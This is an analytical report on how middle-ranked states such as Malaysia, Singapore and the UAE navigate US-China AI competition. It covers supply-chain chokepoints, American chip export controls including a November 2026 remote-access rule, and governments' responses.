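# How middle-ranked states position themselves in AI competition between the United States and China

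## What the leaders can withhold and what other states can do

The United States and China build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and own most of the computers that train and run them. Other governments want the economic and military benefits of these systems, but they depend on companies that answer to Washington or Beijing for much of what they use. A *middle-ranked state*, or middle power, is one outside this pair with enough money, industry, talent or natural resources to shape its own position in AI. It can buy access, build its own models, hold a part of the supply chain that others need, pool resources with its peers, or deal with both leaders.

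### Who counts as a middle-ranked state

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that definitions draw on military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how a country's own diplomats describe it. Writers on AI tend to use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies other than the United States and China. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, lists the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

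Schwab and colleagues drop wealth as a criterion for middle powers because it excludes countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting demanding rules for AI providers. They instead define a middle power by its position. It hosts no developer of frontier models (the most capable models existing at a given time), but its market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how others deploy them. They count a model as frontier if it was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold taken from a California law. France and Canada are borderline cases because their leading AI companies, Mistral and Cohere, train general-purpose models, but estimates put both below the threshold.

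The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* defines middle powers as having significant institutional and industrial capacity, which distinguishes them from the poorest countries as well as from the leaders. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* prefers the term "AI bridge powers", arguing that mid-sized economies could challenge the present order if they combined their resources.

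The choice of definition affects the findings. Defining these states by what they lack groups Kenya with the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. A definition by wealth leaves out Kazakhstan, which has joined both US-led and Chinese-led AI groupings. The wider definition suits the question of how states position themselves, though bargaining power varies enormously within the group.

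### The supply chain and who holds it

An AI system depends on a long chain of suppliers, and different countries dominate different stages.

The AI supply chain begins with minerals and energy. China refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium, which electronics makers need. No country dominates electricity in the same way, because data centres draw on the local grid. The usual problem with electricity is delay. Data centres in Japan and the United States, for example, have had to wait for power, according to BCG (2026), a consultancy's comparison of national AI capacities.

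ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. Their manufacture is the clearest example of a *chokepoint*, a stage in the supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can stop the rest of the chain. Japanese and other European firms supply optics, measuring instruments, wafers and materials.

AI chips depend on several countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs the AI processors that most developers want, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to deliver data fast enough. BCG estimates that South Korea controls roughly 80% of the supply of this memory. Britain has a smaller influence through Arm, whose designs are used for about half of the general-purpose processing at the largest cloud companies. China's main alternative to Nvidia is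 Huawei's Ascend series.

American cloud companies lead in data centres, with China second. The United States also leads in models, with the best Chinese ones about half a year behind. Most Chinese developers release theirs as *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to BCG, total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in late 2025.

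Leadership is least settled in applications, the last stage. ChatGPT, an American product, has the largest audience of any chatbot, but China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea have their most realistic opening in AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where a buyer may care more about who controls the system than about its price.

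### How large the gap is

The United States and China together host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, by ECFR's figure. The table gives four further measures.

| Measure | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | about $286 billion | $12.4 billion | — | Brookings, from Stanford's AI Index |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea: 8 | Brookings, from South Korea's science ministry |
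| Capital spending of top technology companies, 2025 | over $400 billion | $63 billion | — | BCG |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | over 50 gigawatts | 31 gigawatts | European Union: 12 gigawatts | BCG |

Some of these numbers are misleading on their own. The Chinese investment figure leaves out much state-directed funding. The data-centre row includes centres that do no AI work, so it overstates China's position. BCG cites an estimate, based on the stock of AI chips, that American AI computing power is eight times China's; 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly sixteen times. These estimates differ by a factor of two, which is a good reason not to rely on either, but both put China much further behind than its number of data centres suggests.

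Brookings expects five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to put more than $700 billion into capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. BCG, which counts a broader set of companies, expects more than $800 billion. A national programme of a few billion dollars does not change the balance at that scale, and Brookings doubts that any coalition could match the spending dollar for dollar. The gap is slightly narrower when measured by models released. ECFR counted 13 cutting-edge models from the rest of the world in 2024, against 73 from the United States and China. South Korea alone released eight notable models in 2025. But "notable" is a lower standard than "frontier", and Brookings says the Korean models do not equal the best American and Chinese ones.

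### What a leader can restrict

A country that leads can hold back five things:

- Chips. A government can forbid their sale to a country, cap the quantity or attach conditions. Washington first did this to China and in 2025 and 2026 also wrote rules for third countries.
- Remote access to chips. A developer that cannot import chips can rent them over a network in someone else's data centre, unless a government makes the owner turn certain customers away.
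- Use of a model. American developers mostly keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access, so they can cut off a customer or a whole country. In June 2026 a US order barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models for a time.
- Training on a model's outputs. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. The stronger model's owner can prohibit this and try to block it.
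- The pace of development. A laboratory, or the government above it, can train new models more slowly or keep finished ones back for longer.

The third of these depends on jurisdiction. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) argues that whoever has legal authority over a company has authority over its model wherever the model runs, and that Beijing has the same power because Chinese laboratories must register models with the state before release. This is true of models that a company hosts, but much less true of an open-weight model that a foreign user has already downloaded. No government can recall the downloaded file, although Beijing could still block the release of the next version.

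A slowdown, unlike the other restrictions, need not target a foreign state, but it still makes foreign customers and developers wait longer for the next model. Limits on distillation can also affect countries they were not meant for. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, suggests that middle powers use distillation to obtain small, efficient models cheaply, and a ban aimed at Chinese laboratories could stop them from doing this too.

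### Export controls

Most of these restrictions rely on *export controls*, rules that require a government licence before an item, a technology or a service may go to a foreign place or person. Because the rules can apply to people, they can cover foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, as the order of June 2026 did.

Under the *foreign direct product rule*, American controls also cover goods that a company makes abroad using American technology. A European or Japanese manufacturer may therefore need Washington's permission for a sale that involves no American firm. Brookings notes that the rule already covers some chipmaking equipment.

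The current US controls on China date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell it advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with slower versions that stayed under the limits. A year later the department extended the rules to those versions by rating chips on *total processing performance*, a measure of computing power on which an Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000. Nvidia then sold China a weaker chip, the H20. In 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, but later reversed that decision.

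By 2026 Washington had allowed more high-end chips to go to China, but China was restricting their purchase. BCG reports that large Chinese companies could not get clearance to deploy them and that state-funded data centres had to use only domestic chips. This history matters to other governments because a data centre takes years to plan, and the issuing government can refuse or change a licence in that time.

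### Four strategies

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four ways for a state to gain more control over the AI it uses: specialising, aligning with one leader, sharing with peers, and hedging.

A state that specialises concentrates its money on one or two parts of the supply chain until others cannot do without it. ASML and TSMC are the models. Nobody knows which companies will hold such positions in the 2030s, so the strategy requires foresight as well as capital. It also requires protecting companies from foreign buyers. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss that looked at the time like a vote of confidence.

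Alignment means committing to one leader's technology in return for guaranteed access, lower costs and security. It is fast, and a state with something to offer can bargain over the terms, as the United Arab Emirates did with capital and energy. But the junior partner has few options if the leader's priorities change, and it may lose access to whatever the other camp controls. Chatham House advises governments to put the terms in writing, including the conditions under which the leader may suspend supply, and to keep enough engineers at home to be able to end the arrangement.

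States can pool their resources by buying computing capacity together, funding joint research and negotiating as a bloc. Airbus, the European aircraft maker, is the usual precedent. Chatham House expects the European Union to gain some autonomy this way without becoming a frontier AI developer, and thinks smaller groups, such as the Nordic countries or the Gulf states, may find it easier to agree.

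Chatham House uses "hedging" to mean assembling a national system from several foreign suppliers and building at home only where independence is essential. Open-weight models make this easier, but it still takes skilled procurement, since data formats and software interfaces can make a buyer dependent on a single supplier, and mixing American, Chinese and European products may make the United States, China and Europe all suspicious. Chatham House names Singapore and Japan as states that can manage these difficulties.

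These labels fit loosely, as Japan shows. BCG also describes Japan as buying a seat at America's table, chiefly through the investment company SoftBank, which has put more than $60 billion into OpenAI. Both descriptions are fair, since Japan mixes suppliers but the foreign ones in Chatham House's account are American. In the stricter sense, *hedging* means keeping working ties with both leaders so that neither can cut the state off completely. India fits that meaning better. BCG describes it as working with the United States on infrastructure, the European Union on governance and the United Arab Emirates on computing, with some engagement with China through the BRICS group of emerging economies.

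### When each strategy pays

The best strategy depends on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reduces that uncertainty to two variables. These are the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source models or other cheap substitutes.

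Prices give a rough indication of the second variable. In May 2026, by BCG's figures, the best Chinese model cost $1.71 per million tokens (the fragments of text developers use to measure usage), while the best American one cost $11.25. Losing the more expensive model is an inconvenience if the cheaper one does a ministry's work nearly as well, but it is a security problem if only the more expensive one can find the flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker does.

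Fast or slow progress, combined with a large or small gap, gives four possible worlds. Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large gap. A few companies build systems that rivals cannot copy, partly because they have learned to block distillation, and American chip controls remain effective. The U.S. government then has the ability and a reason to ration the best models, so only some states have them. A middle-ranked state's strategy in this world is to hold something the United States needs, so that cutting the state off would hurt both sides.

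We can infer how the other three worlds differ from Chokepoint World using the same two variables. In Tiered Access, progress is slow and the gap is large. A leader still has something worth withholding, but a state that loses access for a year falls less far behind, and there is time to negotiate contracts and guarantees. In Transform or Die, progress is fast and the gap is small, so strong models soon reach everyone, including criminals and hostile states. Withholding them achieves little, and the hard part is adapting an economy and its defences quickly enough. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and the gap is small, so AI comes to resemble other industrial technologies. The gains go to whoever uses it well, and an expensive national model would be hard to justify.

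So if the gap stays small, adoption may matter more than any of Chatham House's four strategies, which do not include it. Winter-Levy and his co-authors nevertheless single out chokepoints as valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that are worst for middle powers. They advise governments to keep their options open where the right choice is unclear, but warn that waiting for certainty can leave a country worse off, as Taiwan would be today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

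The case for chokepoints is good, but few countries have one or could build one soon, and those that have one may not be able to use it. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea against using their supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The foreign direct product rule also gives Washington a say over some of those supplies.

The matrix also does not specify what advanced AI will be useful for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that if the value of AI is mainly military, a great power can withhold its systems and lose little. If the value is mainly economic, the leader profits only by spreading the technology, ideally to its allies too. Leaders could therefore restrict access to very different degrees even when the gap between models is the same.

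### Why full independence is out of reach

*Sovereign AI* usually means a state's effort to control some of the models, data, chips or computing centres it depends on. A Brookings report calls control of every layer "structurally infeasible for almost any country", because the supply chain crosses many borders and depends at many points on a few suppliers. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) similarly argues that in military AI, relying on one patron, mixing suppliers and building at home each change the form of a state's dependence without ending it, since even a home-built system runs on foreign chips. The United States and China are not self-sufficient either. American companies need Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory, and Chinese developers still train partly on Nvidia chips.

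*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) makes the most serious argument for owning a frontier model. If the best systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and no ally can rely on Washington for access, then a state without its own frontier model is at the mercy of those that have one, and it should pay for one whatever the cost. Leicht himself questions these premises, though he thinks the evidence for them is growing. His argument shows what partial control may fail to protect, but it does not refute the objection that owning a frontier model is infeasible, because a state could need one and still be unable to afford it.

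Critics also disagree about whether leverage is a real alternative. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that tying Europe's industry to American laboratories in the hope of gaining bargaining power would only deepen American control. Much depends on which side could more easily leave the deal once it was in place, and that will vary from deal to deal.

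### Spillover and diversion

A restriction or slowdown aimed at one developer can also slow others, an effect called *spillover*. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save effort by riding close behind a leader, sheltered from the wind. If the leader slows, they have to slow too or pull out and face the wind. Chinese laboratories benefit in a similar way by learning from American models, published methods and proven shortcuts. The article estimates that they trail American laboratories by six to seven months and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not follow so closely.

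*Diversion* is the opposite effect, in which a restriction on one developer sends money, chips, talent or customers to others and speeds them up. A customer who loses access to an American model may pay a Chinese or French company instead, and a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia chips may give Huawei the orders it needs to improve its own chips. The effect is not automatic, and ChinaTalk argues that revenue American laboratories lost in a slowdown would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

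The same restriction can cause both effects, and the *frontier lag*, the time by which a developer's best model trails the best in existence, is a poor indicator of either. If American laboratories hold each new model back for an extra six months, and Chinese laboratories also lose six months because they have nothing new to learn from, the lag between them stays the same although both have slowed down. Detecting spillover requires comparing a developer with where it would have been without the restriction, which nobody can observe directly.

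## American chip licences and data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil

Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States announced a licensing scheme for AI chips that covered most of the world, abandoned it before companies had to comply, and replaced it with a narrower one that singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department chose these five countries because it thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up benefiting China. They are a useful test of how controls meant to slow China down affect other countries. Chinese demand helped drive Southeast Asia's boom in data centres, but demand for chips also comes from local telephone companies, research institutes and government AI projects.

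### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for some buyers. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe, could buy chips almost freely. Sales to China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other places under American arms embargoes were almost entirely blocked. Every other country was in the middle tier, including all five that Washington would name in 2026.

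That tier was an odd mix of countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, noted that it included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen, as well as Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO allies. CSIS suspected that placement depended less on friendship with the United States than on whether a government's own export controls were strict enough to stop chips from being re-exported to China.

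Each middle-tier country could import chips totalling 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. CSIS converts this to 49,901 H100s, at about 15,830 TPP each. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at roughly 50,000 H100s and adds that chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count towards it. The Commerce Department would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards.

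Middle-tier countries could obtain more chips than the basic cap allowed. Any company there could buy 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these purchases did not count towards the national cap. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could double its cap, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A data-centre company that met strict security requirements could also apply for its own allowance, which CSIS puts at up to 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. These company allowances were also outside the national cap, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

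American cloud companies could build data centres in middle-tier countries under a single authorisation, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% of it in any one of those countries.

The caps were meant to let these countries use AI while keeping them about a generation behind the frontier. CSIS argued that the caps would tighten as chips improved, because 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300s. This is slightly misleading, because a capped country would have kept the same computing power while the leaders' clusters grew.

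The rule also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad, although American and allied companies could store them in secure facilities in the middle tier. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best open one. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that a foreign company trained on chips covered by US rules. A Malaysian developer that trained a closed frontier model on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed US permission to export it. CSIS warned that this gave middle-tier countries a reason to prefer open models, where Chinese developers contribute the most.

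CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer more than any other country. SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose data CSIS used, projected that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was on course to lease 628 megawatts of that. American plans were also at risk, because CSIS thought Oracle's intended $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably break the 7% limit.

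### Eighteen months without the caps

The United States never enforced the caps. On 8 May 2025, a week before companies had to comply, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the Trump administration had signalled that it intended to repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler. The Commerce Department announced the same month that it would not enforce the rule, though the text remained in the regulations until November 2026. The 2025 episode therefore shows what analysts expected from national caps but gives no evidence of their effects.

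Under older controls, exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, none of them among the five. Since November 2023 they had also needed one to sell to any company that was headquartered in China or another embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the chips were going. Some exporters wondered whether the 2025 announcement had suspended this requirement too. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 stating that it had not, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) report.

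ByteDance therefore could not buy restricted Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean company that owned them. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The next rule was intended to close this *remote access* gap.

Meanwhile, Washington made some direct sales to China easier in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for certain less powerful chips to case-by-case review.

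### The remote-access rule

BIS released its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. The bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale's note *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule.

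The central provision covers data centres everywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if it knows the centre gives or will give restricted companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or one of 23 other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS will decide applications case by case.

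Several details make the limit hard to avoid. Capacity is counted across linked data centres that share work, so an operator cannot get under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer between two sites. The rule also covers intermediaries, so if a Singaporean firm trains a model for a Chinese company, the computing power counts as serving the Chinese company. The obligation continues after the chips are delivered. An operator that bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a restricted company above the threshold must get authorisation, even if it had no part in importing them.

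Suppliers must also collect information about how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the operator will not or cannot provide this, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, so even an operator with no Chinese tenants must document that it has none. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises lenders to make similar checks and to write the rule into loan agreements.

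Data centres that already provided significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one after that date risk future export restrictions. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but receives no answer.

One notable exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content. It could apply to the software that chooses videos for a social-media user, but not to anything that generates text, images or code. Even this exception is uncertain, because Katten found a passage in the rule's preamble suggesting that such operators would need a licence after 90 days anyway.

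### What 12 million TPP buys

The limit of 12 million equals 750 H100s at the rounded rating of 16,000 each, or 758 at the more exact rating implied by CSIS's conversion. By CSIS's ratios, it equals about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 200 of its GB300s.

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| National cap for 2025–2027, AI Diffusion Rule | 790 million | 49,901 |
| Annual purchases by one company without a licence, AI Diffusion Rule | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
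| Computing power for restricted companies without a licence, 2026 rule | 12 million | 758 |

The threshold of 758 H100s is tiny beside the clusters that train leading models. CSIS says OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. An A100 has about a third of an H100's rating, so the threshold is about a tenth of that cluster. The AI Diffusion Rule's company allowances, which BIS set at about a year behind the frontier, reached 270,000 H100s for the end of 2026. The threshold is less than 0.3% of that.

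Training time gives the same impression. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a rating of 15,830 corresponds to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With each running at 40% of that speed, 758 H100s would need roughly ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for the earlier rule's controls on model weights.

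The threshold is therefore far below the scale of frontier training, so it also covers companies that rent chips to adapt existing models or answer customers' questions. A cluster at the threshold would draw around one megawatt, while ByteDance was expecting to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia. Much of that capacity may go to ordinary servers, but using even a small fraction of it for AI chips would exceed the limit many times over.

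### The five countries and the chip designers

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of how the buyer intends to use them or whether it has Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide case by case, considering American security, the quality of each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). BIS can add more countries. The United Arab Emirates has separate and more favourable terms.

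Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, need no licence under this provision if their suppliers report shipments to BIS every month. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for approval. But WilmerHale notes that this exemption does not cover the worldwide control. An American cloud company in Malaysia cannot simply take over ByteDance's business, because it too needs a licence to serve restricted companies above 12 million TPP.

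The rule also affects companies that design chips and pay others to make them. US rules already presume that certain advanced chips leaving a factory are data-centre chips subject to control, unless someone shows otherwise. The 2026 rule removes some ways to rebut this presumption when the designer comes from the five countries or from several groups of countries that Washington already watches. It also requires factories and packaging companies to get a licence before they ship a covered chip for any designer that BIS has not approved or authorised.

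Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the "authorised" category is open only to chip designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries, which do not include Israel. An Israeli company that did not already have "approved" status faced immediate disruption, even if it had never rented a chip to anyone in China.

### How Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia responded

Singapore had been under pressure over Nvidia chips well before the rule. In February 2025, its police and customs began investigating several companies, including the cloud provider Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases. American officials inspected Megaspeed's site that June. The company has since been accused of sending Nvidia chips to China, and says it complies with all applicable laws.

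On 17 November 2026, the day after the rule's release, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying it and exploring "trusted access" for local companies, The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reported. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States carry out checks in Singapore, according to *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* on HeadTopics, a site that republishes news. He also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used the country to get round them.

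Wong also disputed the impression that Singapore is full of Nvidia chips. The country accounted for 22% of the company's reported chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, because most sales booked in Singapore go straight to buyers elsewhere. He thought the country could manage some loss of that trade and was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres. He added that the government knows how those chips are deployed, which is a useful claim when BIS weighs a country's cooperation.

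Malaysia could not make the same claim. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators on 18 November to comply. On 1 December he told parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He wanted a public registry of the buyers so that customs officers could check whether the equipment later left the country. The registry would depend on Washington providing the list.

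Kuala Lumpur has also promised to tell operators not to host or supply the companies Washington blacklisted in the region. But its ministers have tried to calm investors. Johari told operators to carry on with their projects, because the rule affects only the most advanced chips. Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, stressed that western cloud companies dominate the largest Malaysian sites and that data centres do much besides AI. In an interview carried in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, he said that Malaysia would comply and expected to find common ground with Washington.

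Indonesia's response was more tentative. The government announced on 18 November that it was reviewing the rule, asking industry about its effects and seeking a "technical dialogue" to protect legitimate access, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. Habib Dzakwan, a researcher at a Jakarta think tank, recommended that the government consult businesses first and examine how many AI chips the country imports and who uses them.

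These governments are bargaining over the terms of access to American chips. They have little to threaten with, and offering inspections or records is sensible when the licensing agency has said it will reward good enforcement. The drawback is that a foreign government gains a say over which companies may use a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore.

Operators and investors have more reason to worry. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, expected operators with Chinese-owned customers to suffer most and new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," he said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, an article on a German investor site and a weak source, reported that Malaysian data-centre shares fell by more than 10% on 17 November. The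 fall reflects what shareholders feared.

### Whether local developers lose computing power

A developer in Malaysia or Thailand can get computing power by buying chips, renting from a local operator or renting from an American cloud company. Under the rule, buying chips now requires a licence. A local operator can keep renting out the chips it has, but it needs a licence for new ones unless it has an American parent. An American cloud company can add capacity without a licence.

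Hendrichs therefore expects little trouble for firms that rent from American providers. He includes telephone companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects among those affected, because they want to own their chips. If he is right, local developers will first lose control over their computing power, even where the total supply does not fall. That loss is still a spillover, because renting from Amazon does little for a government that wants its own computing centre so that no foreign company can cut it off.

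The effect on total supply could be positive or negative. If an operator fails to get a licence for its Chinese tenants by 17 February, it will have chips and electricity to sell to someone else, and a local developer might rent them at a lower price. This would be diversion in the economic sense. But Chinese tenants also help to pay for new buildings. If they leave and lenders withdraw, operators may never build the next data centre, and local developers would have less choice in 2028.

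The figures available by early December 2026 are not enough to settle this. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year, but those approvals came before the rule and do not show how much capacity is operating. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's economic growth in 2027 in a worst case, with six months of disruption and a quarter of the capacity under construction postponed. That estimate covers the whole economy and does not separate the effects on local developers from those on Chinese tenants.

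Hendrichs mentioned Malaysian deals that were already on hold before the November rule came out. Their backers may have been anticipating the rule, or may have had other reasons to wait. These delays may reflect harm from months of uncertainty about American policy, but counting them as effects of the rule itself would exaggerate the harm it did.

It is too early to tell whether local developers have lost or gained capacity overall. The transition runs until February, new licence applications will take time, and data centres take years to build. Rental prices should respond first. If prices fell after February while construction continued, that would suggest local customers had gained. Higher prices and longer waits for non-American operators would point to spillover, especially if American cloud companies in the same countries were still receiving chips.

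The monthly reports on exempt shipments to American companies would help, since they record quantities and total processing performance (TPP), but they go to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Malaysia's registry could provide the other half of the comparison. The comparison may be easiest to make in Singapore, if Wong's government publishes what it knows about chips in use before and after the rule.

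### The argument over diversion

Washington's case rests on the risk of diversion, which in export control means the unauthorised rerouting of goods, not the economic effect discussed above. The Commerce Department argues that its restrictions mean little if a Chinese company can rent chips abroad that it may not buy, or if a trader can buy chips in one country and smuggle them to another. BIS describes the five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Hendrichs gives this some support, although he expects the rule to hurt his industry. He says that over the past two years, most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies went through Southeast Asia.

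John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years (HeadTopics, *US tightens AI chip export rules*). But renting chips to Chinese companies was generally legal before November, partly because of the department's advice. An operator that followed that advice is in a different position from a smuggler, although both may lose their Chinese customers under the new rule.

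The objection that the rule punishes states for their geography applies mainly to the five-country licence. The worldwide control depends on who uses the chips and treats a data centre in Germany like one in Thailand. The five-country licence depends on where the chips go, so a university hospital in Brazil with no Chinese connection needs a licence that a hospital in Germany does not. BIS could reply that it has to watch the route as well because customer records are no use against someone who falsifies them. That is a reasonable argument for inspections and records, but a less convincing reason to exempt buyers with American parents, who can expand after filing reports while a Singaporean company with equally good records must wait for permission. *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*, published by HeadTopics, describes the result as a two-tier environment for cloud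 providers.

The standards of review are also hard to explain by risk alone. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports a presumption of approval for applications to ship covered chips to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which Washington lists over national-security and missile-technology concerns. Applications for Singapore get case-by-case review, formally the same standard that applies to certain less powerful chips bound for China. BIS may approve most Singaporean applications in practice, but a company seeking bank financing for a data centre there cannot cite a presumption of approval.

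CSIS made a related objection to the 2025 caps. It conceded that many middle-tier countries were never going to build frontier models, but argued that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed. The new rule is milder, with no national caps or general ban, but its terms could change for reasons unrelated to the five countries. Washington released it days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping, and Josh Gilbert, a market analyst, told CNA that it could be used as a bargaining chip. If so, a deal between the United States and China might loosen or tighten the controls without Malaysia or Brazil taking part.

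The legal basis for the rule's attempt to regulate computing as a service is also in doubt. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The bill has not become law, but BIS has since claimed much of that power anyway. The five-country requirement looks easier to defend because it is an ordinary licence for shipping goods. A successful legal challenge could therefore let Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia again, while Malaysian companies would still need US permission to buy them.

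## The United Arab Emirates: investment in exchange for chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has cheap energy and some of the world's richest state investment funds, but it makes no advanced chips. It could offer Washington capital, electricity and, in 2026, the use of its air force, while Malaysia and Singapore could offer little beyond inspections and records. The UAE gave up Chinese technology, promised to invest in the United States and agreed that American companies would run much of the computing capacity in the country. In return, it got easier access to Nvidia's chips than any other state in the Middle East.

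### From Huawei to Nvidia

G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, is at the centre of this bargain. It is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 used to buy Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In December 2023, under American pressure, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 then sold its Chinese shareholdings, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

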